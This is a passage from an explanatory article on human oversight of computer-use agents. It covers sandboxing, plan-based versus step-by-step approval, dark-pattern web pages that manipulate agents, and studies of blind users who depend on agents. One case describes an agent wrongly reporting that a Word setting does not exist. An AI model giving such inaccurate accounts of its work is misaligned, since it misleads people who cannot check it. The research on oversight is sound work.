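One way to reduce prompts is to let the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little harm. Anthropic reports that this cut prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%. A sandbox would help less with the expense claim, because the portal is outside it and pressing Submit has a real effect there.

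People can also approve a plan instead of each step. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising agents on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies didn't help people nearly as much with stopping a problematic action once it was visible. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they could recognise the risky moment.

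Live supervision can also narrow people's attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants could watch an agent use manipulative web pages and approve or veto its actions. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, this oversight helped people avoid the manipulation, but it took mental effort and gave them tunnel vision.

For the expense claim, a single well-designed request before Submit would probably work better than dozens along the way. It should list every value in the form and show the part of the dashboard where the agent got the amount, so that the employee could compare $43,200 with the bar itself. That might take half a minute, which is reasonable for one decision. At the 33 seconds volunteers needed with the best design, approving all 318 steps of a long task would take almost three hours.

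### When the user can't see the screen

Blind people may gain more than anyone from agents that can operate ordinary software. Screen readers present an interface one item at a time, so finding an option in a crowded menu can be slow, and an agent could do it from a short request. But a blind user can't check the agent's work by looking at the screen, and screenshots help only if someone describes them.

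*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studied eight blind people who used an agent in their everyday work for three weeks. The researchers built a layer that let participants give commands, follow the agent's progress and review its actions with a screen reader. Participants issued 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications.

The study used GPT-5, which completed 52.5% of the commands and partially completed another 34%. Later models would probably do better. Partial success is especially awkward because the user has to find out how far the agent got before finishing the job or undoing it.

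In one case, a participant asked for custom margins in Word. The agent failed to find the setting and wrongly reported that it didn't exist. A sighted user could quickly catch this error by opening the menu, but a blind user would have to search the menus with a screen reader, which is the work they had asked the agent to do.

Some participants avoided using the agent for banking, passwords or personal documents. Some also gave up on whole types of task after repeated failures, and a bad experience with formatting in Word could put them off similar work in OneNote. The 52.5% figure therefore applies only to tasks that people were willing to hand over. Participants also wanted help understanding unfamiliar screens and recovering from errors, so that they could stay in control of the work.

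If the portal labels its fields properly, a blind employee filing the expense claim could use a screen reader to hear the amount and date on the form. They could then catch the wrong date, 10 May, but not the wrong amount, because the dashboard's chart may have no text for the screen reader to read, and a description from another vision model could repeat the agent's error. If the dashboard also offered the figures as a table, the employee could check the total without relying on a reading of the chart, and the agent would be less likely to get it wrong.
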